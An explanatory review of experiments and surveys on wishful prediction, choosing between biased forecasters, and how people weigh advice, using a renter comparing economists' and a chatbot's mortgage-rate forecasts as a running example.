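Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested wishful prediction on events that mix chance with knowledge. In the first of six studies, 53 students predicted races between toy cars on a sloping board after the experimenters gave them a reason to prefer one team. The students tended to predict that their preferred team's car would win, especially when the two cars looked equally fast. The researchers also expected more bias on courses full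 of bumps and obstacles, where a slower car can win by chance, but they didn't reliably find it across the six studies. The bias seems to depend more on how evenly balanced the evidence is than on randomness itself.

The participants in these experiments didn't consult forecasters, but the results suggest that source shopping would be most tempting when neither source is clearly better. A renter who can't tell which to trust more, the economists' forecast of 7.5% or the chatbot's 6.5%, is in much the same position as a student with five marked cards out of ten, and the lower figure may feel like a harmless guess. Clear evidence that one source is better should remove much of the temptation. The stakes are different, however, because the students lost at most a few cents by guessing hopefully, whereas the renter will base a mortgage on her guess.

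### Asking what will happen or how likely it is

In another of the card experiments, 46 students saw the same kinds of decks. Half predicted which card the experimenter had drawn, and the other half placed a marker on a scale from "definitely" one card to "definitely" the other. The predictors chose a marked card 72% of the time when it paid and 38% when it cost money. On the scale, the average judged likelihood of a marked card was 53% when it paid and 48% when it cost money.

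A share of predictions and an average probability aren't directly comparable, since someone whose estimate moves from 49% to 51% reverses her prediction. Windschitl and colleagues therefore also counted how often participants who judged likelihoods put the marker on the side of the critical card. They did so 54% of the time when the card paid and 46% when it cost money, so the gap was still only 8 points, compared with 35 among those who made predictions.

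People can judge likelihood almost directly from the number of marked cards, which is rarely possible in life. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, therefore used a real basketball game. They assigned each of 269 students to a team by coin toss and promised a candy bar if that team won. The students watched about six minutes of the game on video, which stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. Some students then said which team would win, and others said which team was more likely to win. Both questions had the same two possible answers, and logically they should get the same one.

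Students' hopes affected their predictions when those hopes conflicted with the evidence. Among students who wanted the white team to win, although it was behind, 74% of those asked to predict the winner chose it, compared with only 31% of those asked which team was more likely to win. Among students assigned to the red team, which was ahead, 76% and 70% chose red.

Park and colleagues found the same pattern with an obstacle race in which one runner held a small lead throughout. Of the students assigned to the runner in second place, 82% predicted that he would win, while 44% judged him more likely to win. In another experiment, all 354 participants were assigned to that runner, and the figures were 66% and 41%. Removing the word "more" from the likelihood question made little difference.

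Park and colleagues think people answer the two equivalent questions so differently because a request for a prediction sounds more like an invitation to share a hunch. They asked 101 people to imagine a coworker asking about a close football game, and to rate whether the coworker wanted an assessment or a hunch. On a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a hunch, "Which team will win?" averaged 3.34 and "Which team is more likely to win?" averaged 2.88. The difference is modest, but it fits with an earlier card experiment in which 44 students gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" for every deck, and only their hunches leaned towards the card that paid.

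Anyone who wants a forecast from a person with a stake in the outcome should therefore ask how likely that outcome is. An estate agent who answers "yes, rates will be below 7%" may mean only that she hopes so, and she might give the same outcome a 40% chance if asked for a number. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which many petroleum experts predicted that an exploratory well would succeed although they had put its chances below 30%. Yes-or-no answers can also give a source shopper more to choose from, since forecasters who all privately think the chance is 40% may split between yes and no. A stated probability can also be checked later with the Brier score.

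Asking for likelihoods doesn't always remove the bias. In the obstacle race, 85% of the leader's supporters judged the leader more likely to win, compared with 56% of his rival's supporters, although everyone had seen the same pictures. In the basketball experiment, the two figures were almost equal. Park and colleagues can't say why the experiments' results differ. One possibility is that people watching the race knew from the start that they would have to forecast it, and may therefore have looked at the evidence with a favourite in mind.

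The less biased answer may also be a poorer guide to what a person will do. Park and colleagues also measured behaviour in the basketball experiment, and it closely followed people's predictions. So a renter might put the chance of a 6.5% rate at one in four and still budget as if it were coming.

### Choosing between sources with known leanings

People may consult agreeable sources because agreement feels good, because they take agreement as a sign of quality, or because they misjudge which source will help them. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, designed an experiment that ruled out the first two reasons. They told 344 participants how many of the 20 balls in an urn were green and how many orange. Participants guessed the colour of one ball drawn at random, and a correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned $10. Before guessing,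 they chose one of two computerised advisers with opposite biases. The screen showed exactly how often each adviser gave each report.

In some rounds, the advisers' bias came from misreporting colours. The green-leaning adviser always reported a green ball correctly but reported 30% of orange balls as green. The orange-leaning adviser did the reverse. In other rounds, the advisers never reported a false colour but sometimes gave no report. The green-leaning adviser revealed 70% of green balls and 30% of orange ones, and the orange-leaning adviser did the reverse.

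An urn holds 16 green balls and 4 orange ones. Without advice, the best guess is green, which is right 80% of the time. For someone who makes the best use of the report, the chance of guessing correctly with each adviser is as follows.

| | Advisers that misreport | Advisers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Green-leaning adviser | 94% | 86% |
| Orange-leaning adviser | 80% | 94% |

When advisers misreport, the green-leaning one is better because it errs only on orange balls, which are rare, so it is wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of draws. The orange-leaning adviser is useless. It reports orange for all the orange balls (20% of draws) but also for 30% of the green ones (24% of draws), so green is the better guess even when it reports orange.

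When advisers stay silent instead of misreporting, a person who expects green does better with the orange-leaning one. It reveals most of the orange balls, which she would otherwise guess wrong, so she errs only on the 6% of draws that are orange and go unreported. The green-leaning adviser mostly reveals balls she would have guessed correctly anyway, and she is wrong on 14% of draws. She should therefore pick the green-leaning adviser if advisers misreport, and the orange-leaning one if they withhold information.

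Participants chose the better adviser in 64% of the rounds with misreporting and in 52% of the rounds with silence, the latter barely better than chance. They chose the better adviser in 89% of control rounds, where both advisers leaned the same way and one was more informative, so they had understood the task.

The choices of 71% of participants fitted a consistent rule with at most two exceptions. Of these participants, 35% chose correctly under both kinds of leaning. Another 35% made the most common mistake, confirmation-seeking, by always picking the adviser that leaned towards the likelier colour. A further 17% always picked the opposite adviser, and 13% picked whichever was more likely to give a conclusive report.

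Advice improved participants' guesses about seven times as much when they chose the better adviser as when they chose the worse one. About half of them also took part in a second stage, in which the researchers assigned them each adviser in turn. From those answers, Charness and colleagues estimated that always having the better adviser would have raised the confirmation-seekers' share of the possible improvement from 41% to 77%. The confirmation-seekers were also worse than others at using whatever report they got, so a better adviser would not have closed the whole gap.

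Many participants seem to have followed their rules deliberately. In a survey afterwards, they often gave careful but mistaken arguments for choosing an adviser whose lean matched the more likely colour. People who did worse on a short cognitive test were more likely to rely on such rules.

### A rule about reliability

Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, ran a similar experiment but let one source be more reliable than the other. Their 201 online participants guessed whether a ball drawn from an urn of ten was blue or red, after consulting either a Blue Expert or a Red Expert. An expert who knew the ball's colour reported it truthfully. Otherwise, the Blue Expert always reported blue and the Red Expert always reported red. Blue was always the more likely colour.

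When both experts were equally well informed, participants chose the Blue Expert, the better choice both times, in 66% of decisions when six balls were blue and 70% when eight were. These figures are close to the 64% that Charness and colleagues found in their rounds with misreporting, which posed nearly the same problem.

In other groups, the Red Expert knew the colour 70% of the time and the Blue Expert 30%. With six blue balls, the Red Expert is the better choice, allowing 82% accuracy against 72% with the Blue Expert. With eight blue balls, the Red Expert is useless, because even after a report of "red" the ball is more likely to be blue. Consulting the Blue Expert would raise accuracy to 86%, from the 80% achieved by always answering blue. Yet participants chose the Red Expert 76% of the time in both groups. In the group with eight blue balls, they guessed 3.4 points less accurately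 than if they had always answered blue. The standard error was 3.9 points, so that shortfall could be chance.

Montanari and Nunnari attribute this largely to base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how likely each outcome was before any report came in, and to the simple rule of consulting the most reliable source. That rule is often sensible, but a forecaster with the better record is no help on a question if nothing she could say would change the decision.

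The participants also misread reports that went against an expert's lean. A Blue Expert reports "red" only if the ball is red, so that report is proof, but participants followed it only 83% of the time. A forecaster's known lean should make forecasts that go against it more persuasive. If an estate agent who is usually optimistic about mortgage rates warns that they will rise, a renter has more reason to listen than if a habitual pessimist gives the same warning.

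The two experiments found people making different mistakes. Charness and colleagues found many people who stuck with the source that leaned towards what they expected, even when the opposite source was better. Montanari and Nunnari's participants abandoned that source as soon as the other one was more reliable, even when they should have stayed with it. People may compare reliability first, and choose the source that leans towards their expectation only when neither is more reliable, which would explain both results. In the rounds that Charness and colleagues used to identify people's rules for choosing, the advisers were mirror images of each other, so neither was more reliable. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. In both, the strength of people's expectations made little difference to which source they chose.

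Both teams deliberately kept wishes out of their experiments. The colours meant nothing to the participants, a correct guess paid the same whichever colour came up, and in the experiment by Charness and colleagues the likelier colour kept changing, so nobody had time to become attached to it. Many people still favoured the source biased towards what they already believed, so that habit alone can't prove that someone wants a particular outcome. Someone who reads only the economists she agrees with may be misjudging evidence, and if economists err by raising false alarms rather than by leaving things out, she may not even be making a mistake. Researchers who count every such choice as source shopping will overestimate how common it is.

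Because these experiments keep wishes out, they also can't show how much hope would add. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Masatlioglu and colleagues (2017) in which participants hoped for a particular outcome but could do nothing with the information. They preferred sources that could resolve more uncertainty about the outcome they wanted, and accepted more uncertainty about the one they didn't want. This suggests that hope also affects the choice of source, at least when accuracy has no practical value.

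### Choosing advisers by their record

The advisers in the urn experiments came with published error rates, but most people judge a source by experience. The nine Oxford experiments by Jaquiery and Yeung imitated this. Their 360 online participants first worked with two computer-generated advisers in turn, then chose which one to hear on each further question. Some judged which box held more dots, as described earlier. Others dated twentieth-century events, for example by answering whether Roger Bannister ran the first four-minute mile before or after a given year. In a third set of experiments, participants answered date questions and found out after each one whether they had been right.

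The experiments varied which two advisers were on offer. The figures are the average shares of choices that went to the adviser named first.

| Advisers on offer | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Agreeing or accurate | 46% | 51% | 17% |

The figures of 45%, 46%, 51% and 52% are statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In both tasks, participants therefore leaned towards agreeing advisers only when they received no feedback. With feedback, they chose the accurate adviser over an agreeing one 83% of the time.

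Jaquiery and Yeung expected people without feedback to prefer the agreeing adviser to the accurate one, but they did not. The averages were near 50%, but individuals varied widely. Some always chose the agreeing adviser, some always chose the accurate one, and the rest fell in between. Perhaps some people cared about agreement and others could tell who was accurate, or perhaps many chose arbitrarily. Jaquiery and Yeung also wonder whether agreement made some participants suspicious. In the dots experiment, the agreeing adviser endorsed 80% of a participant's answers whether they were right or wrong. An honest adviser would agree less often when the participant was unsure, so someone who noticed that the adviser agreed just as often with her worst guesses had a reason to distrust it.

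Participants would have made much larger errors if they had chosen the adviser who agreed with them. In the last two date experiments, they placed events on a timeline, and their first answers were off by almost 16 years on average. Advice from the accurate adviser reduced that error by about 10 years, and advice from the agreeing one reduced it by about a year and a half.

It took surprisingly little feedback to steer people towards the more accurate adviser. Participants answered only 10 to 15 date questions with each adviser before choosing. Where one adviser was right 80% of the time and the other 59%, the better one would have got more answers right over 15 questions in roughly 85% of cases. Most real forecasters differ in accuracy by less than that, and few people check 15 forecasts from the same economist. The evidence that feedback weakens people's preference for advisers who agree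 with them is weaker than it appears in the table. The drop from 63% to 52% in the date experiments is not statistically significant, whereas the fall from 51% to 17% is.

### Searching on after bad news

In Heese and Chen's laboratory experiment, which had the same set-up as their model, one of two options was harmful and cost another participant €4. For some participants, one of the options paid an extra €1.25, so they had a reason to hope that it was the harmless one. For the rest, neither option paid anything extra. After each free piece of evidence, the computer displayed the exact probability that each option was harmful.

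As the model predicted, the bonus made people more likely to keep searching after bad news and to stop after good news. But Heese and Chen found no evidence that the recipients were worse off.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Someone without a bonus thinks at first that each option is equally likely to be harmful. She wants to avoid doing harm but stops looking at evidence once she is 80% sure which option is harmless, so she harms the other person 20% of the time. Someone with a bonus starts with the same belief but takes the paying option as soon as she is 75% sure that it is harmless. Otherwise she keeps looking until she is practically certain that it is harmful, because only then will she give up the money. If she reads the evidence correctly, she takes the paying option two times in three. She is wrong in a quarter of those cases and almost never in the others,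 so she does harm about 17% of the time.

The result depends on how far the bonus lowers her standards. If she took the money at 70%, she would do harm 21% of the time, slightly more than without the bonus. If she cared only about the money, she would take it at once and do harm half the time. The result also depends on how easily satisfied she would have been without the bonus, because someone who would have searched until she was certain cannot improve.

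Heese and Chen estimated from their data what would have happened if the bonus had changed people's choices but not their searching. They concluded that the additional searching reduced harm, offsetting the effect of more selfish choices. Not finding a difference doesn't show that there is none, but the result is consistent with their model.

This is only partly reassuring about source shopping. The participants could stop when they liked the evidence, but they couldn't easily explain away evidence they disliked, because the computer calculated and displayed the answer. A renter who asks one forecaster after another has no such display and can dismiss unwelcome answers, as the less accurate of the two renters in the earlier model does. Forecasters also differ in quality, whereas all the evidence in the experiment was of the same quality.

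### Stakes and sources outside the laboratory

Source shopping involves both a favoured outcome and a choice of forecasters, but most of the experiments in this section had only one of these. People who predicted cards, basketball games and races had a favoured outcome but no forecasters to choose from, while people in the urn and Oxford experiments chose between advisers but had no favoured outcome. Participants in the experiment by Heese and Chen had a favoured outcome and could choose when to stop gathering evidence, but they had only one stream of it. A direct test would randomly assign the colour each person hopes for in an urn experiment, then check whether people who hope for different colours pick different advisers.

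Real stakes could push the results either way. A dollar, a candy bar or €1.25 can produce only mild hope, and a patient who hopes that a tumour is harmless may be far more tempted by a welcome forecast. But she also has far more to lose by being wrong than a student with 25 cents at stake. More realistic tasks may also weaken some of the effects. Jaquiery and Yeung note that earlier evidence of people seeking out agreeable sources becomes less persuasive as tasks become more like everyday life.

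The advisers also differed from the sources people normally consult, because they reported only a colour, a side of the screen or a date, without a name, a profession or a reason. A human economist has a reputation and may have an interest in the answer. A chatbot can explain why 6.5% is plausible and answer objections, so a user who likes its forecast can also get arguments for it. None of these experiments offered a choice between a human and an AI system, so they can't show whether people accept a welcome forecast more readily from one than from the other.

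## Experiments on combining advice from several people

Someone with several forecasts can adopt one, ignore them all or blend them. Psychologists have mostly studied this choice with questions of fact, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, because they can score every answer. Participants rarely have reason to hope for one answer over another, so if they favour some opinions, it is usually because of what they already believe.

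### The first estimate

The most consistent result from the judge-advisor design is that people move too little toward the advice they receive. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) named this egocentric discounting, and *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) still lists it as a robust finding. If two people are equally well informed and make independent mistakes, each should give the other's estimate a weight of 0.5. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reports that the average weight on advice is usually 0.2 to 0.3. A pooled analysis of 129 data sets with about 17,000 participants found 0.39, though some studies with low weights appear to be missing from the published literature.

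In the pooled data, people gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers presented as good, 0.37 to those presented neutrally and 0.32 to those presented as poor. They gave an unknown adviser almost as little weight as a bad one. When people knew nothing about the adviser, they gave more weight to advice on uncertain or subjective matters, such as future stock prices (0.55), than to advice on questions with a definite answer (0.35). Experiments with trivia may therefore understate how far people move towards a forecast.

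*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) found that participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined two other people's estimates, even though they got identical feedback about past accuracy. So a renter with no estimate of their own might average the economists' and the chatbot's forecasts. Two common explanations for ignoring advice are that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, and that they think they are better judges. The experiment tested both, and neither adequately explained the results.

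Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit that people bring into the laboratory. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of his thesis, Jaquiery acknowledges that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that trusting people too readily outside the laboratory can have serious consequences.

### Choosing one estimate or averaging

In 2009, the decision researchers Jack Soll and Richard Larrick examined what people did on each question. Weights of advice tend to pile up at 0 (keeping one's own estimate), at 1 (adopting the adviser's) and somewhere in between. Soll and Larrick counted the first two as choosing and compromises as averaging. Most people did some of each, and they often chose when averaging would have been better. Most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

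Soll and Larrick modeled when choosing one source beats averaging, based on how much the two sources differ in accuracy, how likely the person is to know which is better, and how much the sources' information overlaps. A version with squared errors shows how these factors interact. Suppose one source typically misses by 1.5 times as much as the other, and the better one has a mean squared error of 1. If their errors are independent, averaging gives 0.81, which is better than always picking the better source. If the error correlation is 0.5, averaging gives 1.19, and picking does better only if the person identifies the better source more than 85% of the time. By the earlier symmetry argument, someone who picks the forecast she likes has a mean squared error of 1.63 in both cases.

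Averaging helps most when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) calls bracketing. If the mortgage rate turns out to be 7.0%, forecasts of 6.5% and 7.5% average to the right answer. Forecasts of 7.3% and 7.5% average to 7.4%, which is off by 0.4 points, the same as the average error from picking one at random. Forecasts that are far apart are more likely to bracket the truth. If their errors are independent with a standard deviation of half a point, two forecasts a full point apart bracket the truth 84% of the time, and two that are 0.2 points apart do so only 22% of the time. People are most tempted to shop when forecasts differ widely, which is also when averaging helps most.

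*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026, suggests that people compromise more than Soll and Larrick's work might lead one to expect. Its statistical method treats each answer as two steps. People first decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. In over 100,000 observations from 49 studies, compromising was the most common response, and people seldom adopted advice outright. But studies and participants varied a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

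The task probably affects which strategy people use. Participants in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* averaged extensively, unlike Soll and Larrick's. They repeatedly judged the same kind of display and got feedback after every trial, whereas Soll and Larrick's participants answered varied questions without feedback. A renter comparing mortgage forecasts is closer to Soll and Larrick's participants.

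### Dropping the opinions furthest from one's own

With more than one adviser, people can also choose whose advice to leave out. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, asked 170 students to date 24 events from the last 300 years. The students then saw their own answers next to two, four or eight that a computer had drawn at random from earlier students' answers, and gave a final answer. They earned 25 cents for each final answer with a smaller error than average. The table compares their average error, in years, with the error that simple rules would have produced from the same numbers.

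| | Two advisers | Four advisers | Eight advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 70.4 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Final answer | 51.7 | 50.2 | 47.8 |
| Average of all, including one's own | 46.9 | 42.8 | 40.7 |
| Median of all, including one's own | 46.1 | 41.1 | 36.9 |
| Average without the answer furthest from the group | 48.9 | 41.2 | 38.0 |
| Average without the answer furthest from one's own | 55.3 | 44.6 | 40.2 |

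Advice from two people no better informed than the students cut the students' error by 27%. Advice from eight cut it by only 33%, although taking the median would have cut it by 48%. One reason is that people give their advisers about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) note. If everyone's estimates are equally accurate and independent, the total weight on n advisers should be n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two and 0.89 for eight. If people treat forecasts the same way, a third or fourth forecaster, human or AI, will improve their accuracy less than it could.

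Yaniv and Milyavsky then looked for the rule that best matched what the students had done. With two advisers, it was taking the median. With four or eight, it was discarding the one or two answers furthest from one's own and averaging the rest, which they call egocentric trimming. With eight advisers, trimming two answers predicted the students' final answers with an average error of 29 years, compared with 35.5 for a plain average of all the answers.

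This alone is weak evidence that students dropped distant opinions, because someone who sometimes keeps her first answer and sometimes averages everything would also end up closer to her first answer, overall, than a plain average would. Students kept their first answer about 39% of the time, although fewer than 5% of first answers were right. With eight advisers, the assumption that students never changed their answers predicted about half of them better than egocentric trimming did.

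Their second experiment gives better evidence. The computer gave each of 75 participants two invented opinions per question, one three times as far from the participant's first answer as the other. On average, the final answer gave a weight of 0.49 to the first answer, 0.37 to the near opinion and 0.16 to the far one. Participants who kept their first answer can't explain the gap between 0.37 and 0.16, because they gave no weight to either opinion. Because the far opinion was three times as far away, it still moved the final answer slightly more than the near one did.

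In an experiment on distances between European capitals, which Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed, people gave less weight to advice that was either very similar to or very different from their own estimate. This suggests that people don't always discount advice more the further it is from their own view.

### Is this preference or good sense?

Trimming extreme answers can improve an average when a few people in a group are wildly wrong, because an extreme answer is more likely to come from one of them. If one answer in ten is wildly wrong, a sample of five contains at least one such answer 41% of the time. In the table, discarding the answer furthest from the group beats a plain average with four or eight advisers, but not with two.

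Discarding the answer furthest from one's own is harder to justify, but it can also be reasonable for someone who knows something about the subject. Suppose 80% of advisers are good, with a typical error of 10 years, and 20% are clueless, with a typical error of 100 years. A judge whose own typical error is 20 years gets an answer 80 years away from hers. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that this adviser is good falls from 80% to 4%. But if her own typical error is 100 years, the chance is 83%, so she learns almost nothing about the adviser from the disagreement.

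Yaniv and Milyavsky's participants showed some sense of this difference. The better-informed half gave the far opinion a weight of 0.10, and the less informed half gave it 0.23. But the less informed half gave the near opinion 0.38, which is hard to defend if they knew little. By another measure, how much less accurately the final answers can be predicted without a given opinion, the less informed half relied more on the far opinion than on the near one. So the evidence that poorly informed people favour opinions close to their own is mixed.

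People seem to discard outlying advice sensibly when they have no opinion of their own. Yaniv and Milyavsky describe an experiment in which participants combined forecasts of the next day's temperature for places in Britain. The places were unnamed, so participants couldn't have a prior view, and they mostly discarded the forecasts furthest from the rest. When people do have a view, a similar habit may lead them to treat their own estimate as the centre of the group.

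Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked some participants to estimate a food's calories from other people's estimates, without telling them what the food was. These participants were more accurate but less confident than those who knew the food and could form an opinion first. However, in an older experiment with two-choice questions, which Yaniv and Milyavsky describe, people who formed an opinion before getting advice did best. Forming an opinion first may help when people know something useful about the question.

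These results can be explained without assuming that people want their own answer to be right. Yaniv and Milyavsky considered whether participants thought too well of themselves or were reluctant to go back on an answer. Participants answered in private, didn't have to justify their answers and earned money for accuracy, so they had little reason to save face. Less informed participants also revised their estimates more, which vanity alone wouldn't explain. The researchers think people discount advice far from their own estimate mainly because it fits badly with the evidence they have in mind, though some reluctance to change an answer may also play a part.

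People may stick more closely to their first estimate when their advisers disagree. Yaniv and Milyavsky suggest that people who see experts contradict each other trust all of them less and fall back on their own view. The Indian government seems to have had a similar worry in 2005, when it called for a ban on posting "dramatically different" monsoon forecasts online to avoid confusing the public. If an AI forecast contradicts the economists, the renter could ignore both and keep her original figure.

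### Agreement and confidence

Advice that agrees with a person's view hardly changes her estimate, so the weight of advice can miss its main effect, which is to make her more confident. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (2021) also measured the probabilities people gave to the whole range of possible answers. When a good adviser largely agreed with them, their best guess and its accuracy barely changed, but they became significantly more confident. People already tend to be overconfident, and agreement can make that worse.

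Agreement can raise confidence even when the opinions depend on each other. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, had people revise their estimates of the calories in foods after seeing other people's estimates, which the researchers sampled either independently or interdependently. People who saw the interdependent estimates, which tended to agree more, were more confident but less accurate. Yaniv and colleagues think people notice whether opinions agree but pay too little attention to why they agree.

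People can give too much weight to reports that share a source, even when they know that independent reports are better evidence. In experiments by Yousif and colleagues (2019), participants said that a consensus among independent sources was more believable than one in which several reports relied on the same original source. Immediately afterwards, they still gave the two about equal credence.

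A person can also produce a false consensus by searching. Suppose the mortgage rate turns out to be 7.0%, and eight honest forecasters have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a point. A renter who expects 6.6% has an 88% chance of finding at least one forecast within 0.2 points of her figure, and a 58% chance of finding two or more. If she finds two and remembers only those, she'll believe two experts confirmed her estimate, though all eight forecasts average about 7%.

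### What hope would add

These experiments come close to source shopping when participants favour an answer because it resembles their own. In Yaniv and Milyavsky's first experiment, advisers were identified only by numbers, such as #37, and new ones appeared with each question, so participants could judge them only by their answers. Those who favoured a similar answer were choosing a preferred forecast, though a well-informed participant could defend that as a judgment of reliability. But few people adopt someone else's estimate outright, so the shopper in the earlier models, who takes the highest forecast unchanged, is an extreme case. People more often keep their own estimate, which isn't source shopping.

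People's tendency to favour their own guesses could look like source shopping if hope has influenced those guesses. Suppose that two renters see the economists' 7.5% and the chatbot's 6.5%. The first hopes for low rates, and this has influenced her own guess of 6.6%. The second has no such hope and guesses 7.4%. If both use the average weights from Yaniv and Milyavsky's second experiment, scaled to add up to 1, the first ends up at 6.7% and the second at 7.3%. Equal weights on all three numbers would give about 6.9% and 7.1%. The first renter sides with the chatbot because hope had already moved her own guess close to its forecast, not because she favours the forecast for being welcome.

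## Surveys and records from elections, the economy, the pandemic and auditing

Voters, people living through an epidemic and company directors have hopes about the forecasts they get, unlike most participants in trivia experiments. Researchers have studied these groups through surveys and public records, which capture real wishes but with less control, since researchers can't randomly assign people to support Donald Trump. Some studies record which source a person picks and some how far a forecast moves her own estimate, while many record only what she tells an interviewer.

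### Picking an article in the pandemic

For *Biases in Information Selection and Processing* (2021), Faia, Fuster and colleagues asked 2,440 Americans in May 2020 what they expected from the pandemic, then let them choose an article to read. Participants picked a topic, health or the economy, and chose between a gloomy headline and a hopeful one. The gloomy health headline was about forecasting models predicting a sharp rise in deaths, and the hopeful one was about the virus being less deadly than people had thought. The researchers didn't tell participants which news outlets had published the articles. They then randomly gave each participant either the article she had picked or the other one on the same topic.

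People who already expected bad outcomes were more likely to pick the gloomy article. In a second survey of 1,571 people, 48% of the most pessimistic fifth picked it, compared with 30% of the least pessimistic fifth. The researchers call this confirmation bias, and they found no sign of wishful thinking. People whom the virus threatened most, because of their health or a lost job in the household, didn't avoid the gloomy article, and if anything their worries drew them to it.

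Tappin and colleagues found the reverse with election polls, where hope mattered and expectations hardly did. One possible reason is that a voter can do little with the news that her candidate is losing, whereas someone with a weak heart can act on a warning about a virus. That person may read a gloomy article because they need the information, while hoping it is wrong. It is also hard to say which forecast was welcome, because supporters of lockdowns favoured the gloomy articles too, and a rise in deaths would have proved them right.

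The survey also measured how people treated the article once they had read it. They rated an article 0.6 points more reliable on a seven-point scale if it was the one they had picked. Faia and colleagues gave them up to $50 to spend on advertising the article's unnamed publisher, and they spent about $4.50 more when they had got their pick. (The researchers carried out the decisions of two randomly chosen participants.)

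The participants then estimated again how likely it was that US deaths would pass 200,000 by the end of the year and that unemployment would pass 20%. Readers of the gloomy article became more pessimistic relative to readers of the hopeful one. Among people who had got their pick, this gap was 4 to 5 percentage points larger for the health articles and 8 to 11 points larger for the economic ones.

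Faia and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to information they prefer, but their design can't quite establish that. People who read the gloomy article had wanted it if they got their pick, and had wanted the hopeful one if they didn't. If people who wanted gloom moved towards gloomier answers whatever they read, perhaps because their first answers understated how worried they were, that would also make the gap between readers of the two articles larger among people who got their pick. A third group that read nothing would have shown whether this happened.

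In the second survey, the researchers used a gloomy article from Fox News and a hopeful one from the *New York Times*, the opposite of what most Americans expected from the two outlets at the time. A third of the participants saw the outlets' names before choosing. Liberals were 8 to 9 points more likely than others to pick the gloomy article when the names were hidden, but 16 to 18 points less likely when the names were shown. Among participants who saw the names, pessimism about the pandemic no longer predicted which article they chose.

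So people picked by message when they knew only the message, and by outlet when they knew both. Choosing by outlet is closer to the source filtering that Jansson and Hattiangadi modelled than to source shopping in the strict sense, because the readers took a forecast they might otherwise have disliked from a source they trusted. But outside a survey, a reader can usually tell from the outlet's name roughly what the article will predict, so she can get a preferred forecast just by staying loyal to an outlet.

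Another third of the participants learned the outlet only after choosing. Liberals who learned that their gloomy article came from Fox News offered about $17 less to advertise it, but they revised their forecasts about as much as liberals who never found out, and they became more supportive of future lockdowns. Perhaps they reasoned that things must be bad if even Fox News said so, which would be sensible, since a warning is more credible when it comes from a usually optimistic source.

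### Forecasts for the candidate one supports

The pandemic study recorded both the choice of an article and its effect, whereas most surveys of partisans record only the forecast a person states. One example is the experiment in *Motivated Forecasts* (Marino Fages, 2024), which took place in the week before Argentina's presidential election of October 2023, when prices were rising by about 12% a month. Marino Fages asked 1,162 students and alumni of a large public university to forecast inflation, unemployment and the price of a dollar under each of the three main candidates: Sergio Massa, the economy minister; Patricia Bullrich, from the established opposition; and Javier Milei, who later won.

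Every participant had a chance at one of thirty $100 prizes. Half got extra chances for accurate economic forecasts, and the other half for accurate forecasts of unrelated things, such as football results and temperatures. Marino Fages separately varied whether participants learned the correct current figures before they forecast.

Participants thought a dollar cost about 920 pesos on the black market. Without accuracy pay, the average person's highest and lowest forecasts for the three candidates were 618 pesos apart. Accuracy pay narrowed this gap by 170 pesos, or 28%. The difference between the forecasts for a person's most and least favoured candidates fell by 110 pesos, from 471. The gaps for the official exchange rate narrowed by a similar proportion, but the result was statistically weaker. Accuracy pay made no clear difference overall to the gaps for inflation and unemployment, though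 the unemployment gap shrank by about 5 points among people who hadn't learned the current rate. *Partisan Bias in Economic Forecasts* (Marino-Fages, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, lists unemployment among the forecasts that responded most.

Most of the narrowing came from people making milder forecasts for the candidates they opposed. They had been predicting disaster under the other side more than prosperity under their own.

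Correct information about the present had much less effect. It brought people's forecasts of the official exchange rate closer together but hardly changed the gaps between candidates. Among people paid for accuracy, inflation forecasts spread further apart. Marino Fages suggests that Argentines already follow these figures closely because their economy is so unstable.

Part of the remaining gap may not be bias. A person who thought Milei would bring down inflation had a good reason to support him, so her forecast may have produced her preference. The payment for accuracy was also small, and only forecasts for the eventual winner could be scored.

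People may also have cheered for their side in the survey without believing what they said, and stopped once they had something to lose by it. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* notes that paying people for accuracy consistently reduced partisan disagreement in earlier studies, though by very different amounts. But cheering doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement. Democrats and Republicans swapped their ratings of the economy after Trump's victory in 2024, and the political scientist Matthew Graham concluded that they mostly meant it, according to PsyPost. In *Partisan Bias in Inflation Expectations*, DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025) surveyed the same people before and after that election and found that Democrats reported heightened inflation expectations.

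Whether a person believes her own forecast matters a great deal for source shopping. Someone who gives an optimistic forecast only to support her party may quote an optimistic economist in conversation but budget using a cautious one's forecast. In US surveys since 1980, households' forecasts for the national economy have swung sharply when the presidency changed party, but their forecasts for their own finances haven't. Accordingly, large swings in economic mood have led to little change in spending. The renter's mortgage is a question about her own finances, so there is reason to expect less partisan bias in her budget than in her opinions about the economy.

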